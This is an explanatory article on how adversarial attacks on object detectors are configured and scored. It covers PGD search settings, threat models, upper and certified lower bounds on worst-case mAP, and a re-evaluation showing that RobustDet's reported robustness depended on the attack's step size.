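# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of object detectors: how attack settings are chosen and when worst-case results are conservative

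## What is attacked in an object detector, and which settings must an evaluator choose?

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image, drawing a box around each one and naming its kind. Automated vehicles, surveillance cameras and medical imaging tools use it. Modern detectors are neural networks, which have a well-known weakness. A small, deliberate change to an image's pixels can make their output badly wrong, even when a person looking at the image notices nothing. Researchers call such a change an adversarial attack, and a detector is robust to the extent that it keeps working under one.

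How robust a detector appears depends on how the evaluator attacks it and scores the damage. Both the attack and the scoring start from the detector's output.

### From candidate boxes to a score

A detector starts with far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the image. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), Chow, Liu and colleagues describe each candidate as four numbers for position and size, an objectness score between 0 and 1 for whether the box holds an object, and a probability for each class. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (2024), Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues note that in detectors without a separate objectness score, the class confidence also indicates whether the box holds an object.

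The candidates are filtered in two steps. A confidence threshold removes those with low confidence, then non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. NMS keeps the most confident box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the most confident remaining box. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, while two boxes of the same size have an IoU of 0.5 if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

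The NMS limit is a compromise because wide suppression removes false alarms but, in a crowd, also deletes correct boxes around neighbouring objects, as *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) explains. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced a detector that avoids NMS by predicting the final set of boxes directly, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes one with both an NMS-free path and a conventional one. Anyone testing YOLO26 has to state which path produced the result.

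Scoring uses IoU again. A detection is correct if its class is right and its IoU with a real object reaches a threshold, often 0.5, and each real object can match only one box. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Suppose an image holds two cars and the detector returns three boxes labelled "car". The scorer works down the list from the most confident:

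| Box | Confidence | IoU | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 with first car | correct | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 (a hedge) | false alarm | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 with second car | correct | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the last two columns into one number. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the procedure used for COCO, a standard image collection with 80 object classes. It samples 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, takes the highest precision available at or above each level, and averages these values. In this example, that precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and 2/3 after it, so AP is about 0.83. The mean of AP over all classes is called mean average precision, or mAP.

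COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, while the older PASCAL VOC 2007 challenge used 11 recall levels and a single IoU threshold of 0.5. Papers also use the term "mAP" differently. Chow and colleagues use it for the mean over classes, whereas Nguyen and colleagues reserve it for the mean over IoU thresholds.

These details can change a score even without an attack. Raising the IoU threshold in the example from 0.5 to 0.75 turns box C into a false alarm and lowers AP from 0.83 to 0.50. Halving all three confidences with the IoU threshold at 0.5 leaves AP at 0.83, because AP depends only on how the boxes are ranked, but a braking system that ignores boxes with confidence below 0.5 would then miss both cars. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) lists among the deficiencies of AP that it gives no guidance on where to set the confidence threshold, though people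 who deploy detectors do set one. An online object detector that the paper cites uses a threshold of 0.8.

### The attack as a search

Training adjusts a network's weights so that a loss, a number measuring its error, goes down. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image so that the loss goes up. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write this as a maximisation:

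maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, δ the perturbation added to it, θ the weights, and y the true boxes and labels. The condition on the right limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε, the perturbation budget. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each value change by up to about 3 per cent of its range.

What an attack budget allows depends on the norm and on how the attack applies the limit. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors built to react weakly to small input changes, limits the L2 norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. On a 300 by 300 pixel colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 2 allows a change of about 1/255 per value if the attack spreads it evenly, but the attack may also concentrate the change on a few pixels. Attacks that use the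 per-pixel norm also differ in how they apply its limit, ε. Winter and colleagues found that EBAD strictly limits the total change in the finished image to ε, while CAA applies ε only to each step of the search. The images that a third attack, OSFD, produces at ε = 5 differ from the originals by up to 7.

The standard way to search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

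xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for every pixel value, which direction raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, α is the step size, and Π clips the result back to within the budget around the original image. With ε = 8 and α = 2, four steps can carry a pixel to the edge of the budget, and later steps let it turn back if the gradient changes sign. With α = 8, a pixel that starts from its original value can only ever end up 8 below it, 8 above it or where it began.

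Testers often start the attack from a random point inside the perturbation budget, and some restart it many times and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD reaches about as high a loss as any gradient-based attack can. However, the evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and it may not carry over to detectors, which have more than one loss to maximize.

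### Several losses, several ways to fail

A detector's loss is normally the sum of a classification loss, a localisation loss and an objectness loss. The classification loss grows as the predicted probability of an object's true class falls, the localisation loss adds up the errors in a box's position, width and height, and the objectness loss penalises errors in predicting whether a candidate region contains an object. An attack can try to increase any one of these losses or a combination of them.

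The main failures are vanishing (the detector misses objects), fabrication (it detects objects that are not there) and mislabelling (it finds an object but assigns it the wrong class). Chow and colleagues produce all three with a family of attacks called TOG. For vanishing, they change the image to reduce the objectness loss against a false target with no objects, which lowers the candidates' scores. For fabrication, they increase the same loss against the same target. For mislabelling, they keep the boxes, replace the labels with chosen wrong ones and change the image to reduce the loss against this false target.

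Other attacks target non-maximum suppression (NMS), the stage that removes duplicate detections. As Winter and colleagues describe in their survey, Daedalus shrinks boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS keeps a dense set of false detections, and ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly placed boxes so that NMS keeps them instead of the well-placed ones.

A detector's classification and localisation losses are linked. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang found that a single PGD step with budget 8 against the classification loss alone also worsened localisation, and that attacking the localisation loss alone also worsened classification. Both tasks use the same underlying network, and NMS links them further by using both scores and positions. But the two gradients only partly agree in direction, so a tester who increases one loss cannot assume that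 the other is near its maximum.

None of this arises in ordinary image classification, where the model gives each image one label and an attack either makes that label wrong or fails. The standard measure there is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a PGD attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces this measure to Mądry and colleagues.

An attack on a street scene might hide one of six pedestrians from the detector, add a false traffic light and shift the box around a van. Papers differ on which changes count as success. For vanishing attacks, Chow and colleagues measure the share of previously detected objects that no box covers any more. For fabrication attacks, they measure the share of images in which the number of detections rises, so an image with one false car counts the same as an image with a hundred. Winter and colleagues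 report that the EBAD paper counts a mislabelled object at an IoU above 0.3, while the paper on a vanishing attack called ASC requires 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies by detector.

mAP avoids these disputes but brings a difficulty of its own. It ranks the boxes from the whole test set together, so it is not an average over images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise testers to run several attacks, record each image's result under the most damaging one, and only then average. With a classifier that is easy. With a detector the tester first has to decide what "most damaging" means for a single image, and mAP over the test set does not settle it.

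### Threat model, search and scoring

An attack configuration is the set of choices used to produce one robustness score. These choices fall into three groups. The threat model defines what the attacker knows and may change. Search settings determine how the evaluator looks for an image that degrades detection within those limits, and scoring settings determine how the detector's output is converted into the score.

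The attacker's access to the model is the part of the threat model that affects results most. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the tested model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and hopes it also works on the tested one. When Chow and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector using its own gradients, its mAP fell from 83.43 to 0.56 per cent. Images computed on a different detector, SSD300, lowered it to 56.87, and images computed on Faster R-CNN only to 79.47. An attack can also weaken when transferred between implementations of the same design. Winter and colleagues report that TOG's untargeted attack cuts the mAP of TOG's own YOLOv3 implementation from 78.72 to 1.88, but that of a separate implementation only from 75.84 to 59.47.

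Recent studies combine these settings differently. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) re-tests published defences under a single protocol. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies one fixed attack protocol to a range of detectors. Lébé and colleagues use PGD and TOG alongside DAG, an older attack that pushes candidate boxes towards wrong labels.

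| Group | Choice | Li and colleagues | *Fluently Lying* | Lébé and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Access | white-box | white-box in the main tests | white-box |
| Threat model | Budget | 8 of 255 per pixel value | mainly 2, 4 or 8 of 255 per pixel value | L2 norm, size set per dataset |
| Search | Algorithm and steps | PGD, 20 steps of ε/4 | PGD, 10 steps of ε/4 | PGD (40 steps), DAG (100), TOG (50) |
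| Search | Loss | classification, localisation, or a class-weighted sum | sum of all detection confidences, pushed down | classification, localisation, and the TOG losses |
| Scoring | Metric | AP at IoU 0.5 | mAP | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
| Scoring | Test images | 4,952 from PASCAL VOC 2007 | first 1,000 of the COCO 2017 validation set | PASCAL VOC and two safety-critical sets |

The grouping matters because a lower score means something different depending on which group of settings the tester changed. The threat model determines the quantity to measure, which is the worst outcome among all the images it allows. Carlini and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is usually intractable. Every search stops at some allowed image, so its score can overstate the detector's worst-case robustness but not understate it. Suppose a detector scores 30 mAP after a 10-step attack and 20 after a 40-step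 attack under the same budget. The 30 was an overestimate because the shorter search missed worse images, and this is true whatever one assumes about real attackers. *Fluently Lying* checks for this problem by running attacks of up to 100 steps to see whether its 10-step results hold.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes the same distinction when it describes adaptive attacks, which a tester designs with full knowledge of the defence and which only the threat model restricts. Carlini and colleagues likewise hold that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break a defence, however useful the finding is. If a defence is claimed to be robust to perturbations up to an L2 norm of 1.5, a damaging image found under some other norm does not refute that claim.

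Doubling the perturbation budget from 8 to 16, or giving the attacker the model's weights, also lowers the score, but these choices make a claim about attackers that people can reasonably dispute. The operator of a car-park camera may object that nobody with a motive to fool it has its weights or can edit its video feed pixel by pixel. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded perturbations are a highly limited match for real threats, and that real attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars crash. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Whether a harsh threat model gives a conservative estimate therefore depends on the conditions it is compared with.

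Scoring settings involve neither kind of claim. Raising the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 changes what counts as damage but leaves the attacked images the same.

Whether the choice of loss is part of the attack search or the threat model depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants any damage at all, trying the classification loss and then the localisation loss is part of the search, and the tester should keep whichever harms the detector more. If the attacker wants one pedestrian to disappear, the choice between vanishing and fabrication is part of the attacker's goal, which Carlini and colleagues count as part of the threat model. Lowering mAP by adding many false boxes would not show whether the attacker can hide that pedestrian. These attacks typically raise a loss over the raw candidates, while mAP is computed from the boxes that remain after the clean-up steps, so a higher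 loss does not guarantee a lower mAP. The stronger search is therefore the one that produces the lower score on the stated metric.

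## In what sense is a worst-case result conservative?

Reporting the lowest score that any attack produced is cautious by some comparisons and optimistic by others.

### Why look for the worst case?

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing a model with deliberate attacks. The first is security, since someone may want a malware filter to pass a malicious file or a car to misread a road sign. The second applies even when nobody intends harm. Real surroundings vary at random, and random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. An attack searches for the failure directly, so if a capable attacker cannot make the system fail, chance probably won't either. The third reason is scientific. Machines come close to people on many image tasks, yet small perturbations can reduce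 their accuracy to that of random guessing, which suggests that machines reach their decisions very differently.

These aims call for different tests, as when one person wants to protect a particular spam filter from outsiders who cannot see the model and another wants to measure the worst-case robustness of a car's vision system. But Carlini and colleagues argue that all these aims require an estimate of the model's maximum vulnerability, so the tester should assume an adversary willing to spend as long as the best attack takes. They also assume that this adversary has full knowledge of the defence, following a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a design should stay secure even when the enemy knows it.

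A failed attack is evidence that random disturbances allowed by the threat model are unlikely to cause failures. A successful attack shows that a damaging image exists, but not how often one occurs by chance. Sensor noise might hide a pedestrian from one detector a million times more often than from another, even if both miss the pedestrian under attack. This is one reason some researchers prefer typical-case measures.

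### An upper bound on the worst case

Suppose the detector, test images, threat model and scoring method are fixed, and configurations differ only in their search settings. Let m(c) be the mAP under configuration c, and let m* be the lowest mAP that any allowed set of perturbed images would produce.

Every search ends with images that the threat model allows, so m(c) ≥ m* for every configuration, including the one with the lowest score:

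min over c of m(c) ≥ m*

Suppose a detector scores 50 mAP on clean images, and four attack configurations bring it down to 38, 31, 22 and 24. The inequality shows that m* is at most 22. The mean of the four scores, 28.75, is also an upper bound on m*, but a looser one, because a mean is never lower than the smallest value in it. The mean is the score to expect if an attacker picks one of these four configurations at random.

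So the score of 22 either matches or overstates the detector's robustness to the strongest possible attack. It is conservative only as an estimate of performance under milder conditions, such as no attack, where the detector scores 50, or an attacker limited to the first configuration.

The measured worst case of 22 may not be conservative even for a weaker attacker. An attacker without the detector's weights can do no more damage than one who has them, so the weaker attacker's true minimum is at least m*. But 22 is also at least m*, so it could be above or below the weaker attacker's minimum. Suppose the four configurations all use the detector's own gradients, and a fifth attack, computed on another model, produces a score of 19 within the same perturbation budget. Then 22 was too optimistic even for an attacker without the weights. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that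 the defence masks its gradients, which gives white-box attacks little useful information. They recommend running transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks alongside the usual ones, and note that no attack is the strongest on every model.

Ordinary conditions outside the threat model raise a similar problem. Fog can change pixel values by far more than 8, so a test with a budget of 8 doesn't establish how well the detector works in fog, where it could score below 22. For defences that claim general robustness, Carlini and colleagues advise separate tests with rotations, common image corruptions and random noise.

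### Certified detection: a lower bound

An attack can only lower the upper bound. Raising the lower bound requires a proof that no allowed perturbation can reduce mAP below a certain value. If a proof guarantees at least 4 mAP for the detector in the example, then 4 ≤ m* ≤ 22. A better attack or proof could narrow this 18-point range, but until then the true value could lie anywhere in it.

The direct way to get such a proof is to follow every possible perturbation through the network, layer by layer, and work out the range of possible outputs. This takes too much memory for detectors of practical size. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, estimate that even a basic version may need more than 5,000 GB for a YOLO network with 640 by 640 pixel images. Researchers have therefore worked on much smaller problems. *VerifIoU* (2024) bounds the worst-case IoU of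 a detector that looks for a single object, an airport runway, and leaves non-maximum suppression to future work. The YOLO task in an annual contest for verification tools, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), uses 52 by 52 pixel images and the raw boxes before any clean-up. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network to make the proofs manageable.

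Another approach, median smoothing, wraps the detector in a procedure that is easier to reason about. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Detection as Regression*. They make 2,000 copies of an image, add Gaussian noise to each, run the detector on every copy and take the median of each output value, such as the left edge of a box. They chose the median because a few extreme boxes can shift a mean a lot.

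The guarantee comes from the noise. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an L2 norm below ε, the median under attack must stay between these two percentiles of the values seen without an attack:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives roughly the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles for the left edge of a car's box are pixels 100 and 108, no allowed perturbation can move the median outside that range. In practice the range is slightly wider, because 2,000 copies only estimate the percentiles. The procedure tries all 16 combinations of extreme values for the four edges and takes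 the one with the lowest IoU with the real object. The box counts as certified if that IoU is still above 0.5 and the label cannot change.

Taking medians is difficult in practice because a detector can return a different number of boxes for each noisy copy. If it detects a dog in only some of the copies, every car after the dog in those lists moves down a place, and the medians combine boxes from different objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by label and location and sort them before taking medians. They also remove most of the noise from each copy before detection. Without this denoising, but with the same grouping and sorting, certified AP falls from 4.18 to 0.44 per cent.

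Their main results on COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, are as follows:

| Detector | AP, original | AP, smoothed | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66 | 31.93 | 4.21 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28 | 30.53 | 1.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47 | 29.89 | 1.54 |

These guarantees are low, even though the perturbation budget is very small. An L2 norm of 0.36, spread evenly over a 300 by 300 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by less than a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Smoothing also lowers YOLOv3's score on clean images by almost 17 points, and running the detector 2,000 times per image is far too slow for most uses.

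When Chiang and colleagues ran DAG with 20 steps against their most robust smoothed detector, recall fell by only 1.1 per cent, much less than the certificate allows for. They concluded that the bound is probably quite loose. They may well be right, but a weak attack could also explain the gap. They estimated each gradient from five noisy samples, while the smoothed detector takes its medians over 2,000, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks on randomised defences need to average over enough of the randomness to work properly. The true minimum recall could therefore be close to either the certified bound or the recall measured under attack.

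*COMMIT* (2024) later adapted median smoothing to systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser-based distance sensor. Its certificates cover a range of transformations of the scene.

### Certificates against patches

A patch attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only within a small region. Most of the image therefore stays untouched, which makes a different kind of proof possible.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs a second network alongside an ordinary detector. Each feature in this network depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a few features. The network marks where objects seem to be, and the system raises an alert if the detector has drawn no box at a marked place. An object is certified if, for every allowed patch position, enough evidence remains to mark it after all the evidence the patch could touch is set to zero. The measure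 is certified recall, the share of real objects that pass this check.

For YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, with a 32 by 32 pixel patch on a 416 by 416 pixel image, certified recall was 24.6 per cent for patches far from the object, 18.6 per cent for patches close to it and 7.5 per cent for patches on top of it. Xiang and Mittal call certified recall conservative because one successful patch at any position disqualifies an object, while a real attacker may have only a few positions to choose from. But the measure is generous in counting an alert as a successful defence, since an attacker who only wants to interrupt the system can set off alerts without breaking the guarantee.

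*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for alerts. The method draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each side of each line, it blanks out that side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, which gives 120 masked images in total. Some of the masks cover the whole patch, so the attacker has no influence over boxes found in those images. A merging step then removes duplicate boxes, and part of the proof is checking that this step cannot discard the object altogether.

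They also re-ran DetectorGuard with the same detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1 per cent of the image. DetectorGuard does not guarantee the class label, so the fair comparison uses a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores labels as well:

| Certified recall, per cent | Patch far away | Patch close | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, PASCAL VOC | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
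| ObjectSeeker, PASCAL VOC | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |

The position of the patch also makes a large difference. On PASCAL VOC, ObjectSeeker guarantees 61.9 per cent of objects if the attacker must stay well away from them, and 21.5 per cent if the attacker may cover part of them. Xiang and colleagues found that allowing the patch anywhere in the image gives the same result as allowing it only on the object, so the lower figure applies to an attacker who can put the patch anywhere.

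None of these figures is a lower bound on mAP. In these tests, an object counts as detected if some box covers any part of it, whereas mAP usually requires an IoU of at least 0.5. Certified recall also doesn't count false alarms. An attack that adds many false car detections can greatly reduce precision, and therefore mAP, even while every certified object remains detected.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested nine uncertified and two certified defences against an existing patch attack, T-SEA, using one to three patches. Two uncertified defences, PAD and NutNet, stayed above 80 per cent AP throughout and did better than the certified ones. But for either kind of defence, a score under one attack is only an upper bound on the worst case. A new attack designed against PAD could lower its score, while no attack within the threat model can push recall below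 its certified value. The paper also found that ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches, which limits how many its guarantee can cover in practice. In a small trial by Xiang and colleagues with two patches of half the size, certified recall on 200 PASCAL VOC images was 51.7 per cent for patches far from the object and 5.1 per cent for patches on it.

### Both bounds must concern the same detector

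The 4.21 per cent that Chiang and colleagues certify applies only to the smoothed YOLOv3. An attack could reduce the original YOLOv3's AP to 1 without contradicting the proof, because the original is a different detector. To write 4 ≤ m* ≤ 22, a tester has to both attack and certify the smoothed version, using the same images, budget and metric. The clean score of 50 has to come from that version too.

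Liu and colleagues make this objection to smoothing and set out to certify an unmodified YOLO detector, including its non-maximum suppression (NMS) step. Their method samples random perturbations within the budget, estimates the resulting range of outputs, and checks whether a correct box survives NMS for every output in that range. If an output fails the check, the method tests whether the detector can actually produce it. If the detector can't, the method removes that output from the range and repeats the check.

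This establishes, with a chosen level of confidence, that the object remains detected for at least a share 1 − α of the random perturbations. By their formula, setting both α and the allowed chance of error to 1 per cent requires about 2,000 samples for the main step of the range estimate. That number is feasible for full-size detectors, but it leaves up to 1 per cent of the perturbations uncovered, and an attacker would look for those. The method therefore gives useful information about random disturbances but no lower bound on m*. Such a bound is still missing for large detectors in their original form. Lébé and colleagues likewise describe formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

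A robustness proof also covers only the images it was run on. Carlini and colleagues stress this limit, which proofs about cryptographic algorithms don't have.

### Choosing the worst attack image by image

An attacker may use a different method on each image, so the worst case should allow for that. For recall at a fixed confidence threshold, this only requires minimizing the number of objects found in each image separately, because these numbers add up to the total for the test set and perturbing one image does not affect the others.

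Suppose two images contain ten objects each. Attack A leaves two objects detected in the first image and eight in the second, and attack B does the reverse. Each attack alone reduces recall to 50 per cent, but using A on the first image and B on the second reduces it to 20 per cent. Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing the strongest attack for each image in this way when evaluating classifiers, and AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, does the same. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result.

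With mAP the sum breaks down, because the metric ranks the boxes of each class across all images. A false alarm in one image can lower the precision at which a correct box in another image counts. Take two images with one car each. In the second image, the detector finds the car with confidence 0.6 and makes no mistakes. The tester has two attacks for the first image:

| Attack on the first image | Boxes in the first image | AP, first image alone | AP, both images |
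|---|---|---|---|
| A | false alarm at 0.2, correct box at 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| B | correct box at 0.95, three false alarms at 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Attack B seems harmless on the first image alone, since the correct box still ranks first. In the joint ranking, its three false alarms rank above the correct box in the second image and reduce the precision at that box to 2/5. A tester who chose the attack with the lower AP in each image would pick A and report a score of 0.83, although B lowers the score to 0.70.

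Finding the true minimum would mean trying every combination of attacks across the test set, and four attacks on 5,000 images give 4^5,000 combinations. The inequality is still useful because any mixture of allowed images is also allowed, so its mAP is an upper bound on m*. A tester can calculate mAP for each attack separately and for a few sensible mixtures, then keep the lowest value. They cannot assume that the image-by-image mixture will have the lowest mAP.

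The same problem arises with certificates. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which covers models that list the objects in an image without locating them, puts a lower bound on the number of correct labels in each image. It adds up these counts to get certified precision and recall. Chiang and colleagues calculate certified precision and recall at five confidence thresholds and use them to derive a lower bound on AP. They consider the worst case separately at each threshold, but a real attacker has to use the same set of images for all five. This alone could make their certified AP lower than any attacker can achieve.

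### The minimum of many noisy scores

The inequality holds exactly on a fixed set of images. Even if an attack succeeded because of a lucky random start, the detector did get that score on the images the attack found. The lowest score becomes unreliable when the tester uses it to predict results on other images or from other random starts.

Suppose a tester runs 20 equally strong configurations, each with a long-run mAP of 24, and keeps the lowest measured score. If each score differs from 24 by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest score will average about 22.1, which is 1.9 points too low. The expected error is about 1.0 point with 4 configurations and about 2.5 points with 100.

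If 24 is also the true long-run minimum, the reported 22.1 is below it, which violates the inequality. This error is cautious because it understates robustness, but it distorts comparisons. If two detectors are equally robust, one tested with 20 such configurations will seem about 0.8 points weaker than one tested with 4.

The effect is often smaller in practice because testers usually run all configurations on the same images. If those images happen to be hard, all the scores drop together, and this shared error does not affect which score is lowest. When the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected bias with 20 configurations falls from 1.9 to about 0.9 points.

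The tester can remove the bias by rerunning the lowest-scoring configuration on fresh images with new random starts, where its expected score is 24. The first result still holds for the images used in that run.

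## How far do step size, number of steps and loss change the measured robustness?

One published defence kept more than half of its detector's accuracy when the attack took large steps, and almost none when the steps were four times smaller. Most defences lose much less accuracy when the attack's search improves, but this case shows how badly an evaluation can overstate robustness under the same threat model.

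### RobustDet and the smaller step

Most defences for detectors rely on adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. This usually reduces accuracy on clean images a lot. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) attributed this loss to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. They built a detector, RobustDet, that processes the two kinds of image with different filters. A small network called the discriminator first computes a set of weights from each image. The detector then uses these weights to mix several banks of filters, so that clean and attacked images should each get a mixture that suits them.

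RobustDet appeared to perform much better than MTD, Zhang and Wang's adversarial training method. On PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8, RobustDet scored 75.4 on clean images and 41.5 under an attack on the classification loss, compared with 48.0 and 29.1 for MTD.

Li and colleagues re-tested RobustDet with its released code and weights, keeping the budget ε at 8 and changing only the step size of PGD. Earlier evaluations had used a step size of ε. Li and colleagues compared ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, found that ε/4 did the most damage, and ran 20 steps of that size. RobustDet's score under the classification attack fell from 41.5 to 0.7, below the 1.3 scored by an undefended SSD detector.

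The table compares the results in the RobustDet paper with those from the re-evaluation. All detectors are versions of SSD, and all scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The class-weighted attack raises both losses at once, with weights that correct for some classes having more objects than others.

| Detector | Evaluation | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-weighted attack |
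|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | RobustDet paper | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Undefended | re-evaluation | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| MTD | RobustDet paper | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 18.2 |
| MTD | re-evaluation | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| RobustDet | RobustDet paper | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| RobustDet | re-evaluation | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Under the classification attack, RobustDet went from 12.4 points ahead of MTD to 18.9 points behind it, so anyone who chose between the two defences using the original numbers would have picked the wrong one.

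Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the discriminator, which they say worked only on large perturbations and missed attacks made of several small updates. This is plausible given how Dong and colleagues trained it. They used 20-step PGD images and followed the attack settings of earlier work, where each step used the full budget. If it starts from the original image, such an attack changes each pixel value by 8 or not at all, whereas steps of 2 allow nine levels of change. The discriminator may have classified images with these finer changes as clean, in which case the detector would have used the filters meant for clean images.

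Small steps probably also helped the search. The gradient reflects the discriminator's weights because they are part of the network, but it is only accurate close to the image where the attack computes it. A step of 8 can overshoot the point where the discriminator's output changes.

Dong and colleagues recognised that someone could attack the discriminator, so they trained it to keep its outputs for clean and attacked images apart by a margin. Without this part of the training, the score under the classification attack was 37.3 instead of 41.5. They also tested RobustDet against DAG with 150 steps, where it scored 52.0, and against PGD with 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, where its score changed little with the number of steps. They took the stable PGD scores as a sign of strong robustness, but scores can also level off because the search is stuck, and adding steps of the same unsuitable size does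 not fix that.

### How many steps are enough?

The best step size depends on the number of steps. With a budget of ε = 8 and steps of ε/10, PGD needs 10 steps to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, and 20 to cross from one edge to the other. A 20-step attack therefore leaves little room to correct early steps in the wrong direction. With steps of ε/4, the full crossing takes 8 steps and leaves 12 for refinement, which may be why this size performed best. Smaller steps might work better in a much longer attack.

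Zhang and Wang also plotted scores against the number of steps. Their undefended detector's score approached zero within a few steps, while the scores of the adversarially trained detectors stayed fairly level. MTD still scored about 20 under the strongest attacks in the later re-evaluation, so its level curve did reflect some real robustness. RobustDet's curve had the same shape, even though that detector had no real robustness.

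Larger experiments on image classifiers gave similar results. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss usually levelled off early, at a lower value than that reached by a method that adjusts its step size. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

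The re-evaluation by Li and colleagues also covered panoptic segmentation, a related task that assigns every pixel to an object or a background region. On an undefended model, their 20-step attack on the classification loss reduced the standard quality score to 1.5, compared with 12.3 for an earlier published attack.

### Which loss does the most damage?

In the re-evaluation, MTD scores 19.6 when the attack raises the classification loss and 38.1 when it raises the localisation loss, with the same detector, budget, step size and number of steps. A tester who ran only the localisation attack would report almost twice the robustness.

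The gap was much smaller in the original MTD evaluation, 29.1 against 31.9. Step size is a less certain explanation for the fall from 29.1 to 19.6 than it was for RobustDet, because Li and colleagues trained their MTD detector differently, and it scores 7.3 points higher on clean images. The score under the localisation attack also rose in the re-evaluation, which a stronger search alone could not explain. The lowest score for MTD hardly changed, from 18.2 under the class-weighted attack in the RobustDet paper to 19.6 in the re-evaluation. Reporting the lowest score over several losses would therefore have given nearly the same result for this defence both times.

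However, MTD's advantage over plain adversarial training disappeared in the re-evaluation. For each training image, MTD makes one attack on the classification loss and one on the localisation loss, then trains on whichever raises the total loss more. Zhang and Wang reported that this beat plain adversarial training on the total loss by 10.8 points under the classification attack. In the re-evaluation, plain adversarial training scored 20.7 and MTD 19.6.

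Li and colleagues then compared losses on three more modern detectors, using COCO and a budget of 4. They adversarially trained each detector twice: once starting from an ordinary backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, and once from a backbone that had already been adversarially trained as a classifier. The scores are again AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Starting backbone | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-weighted attack |
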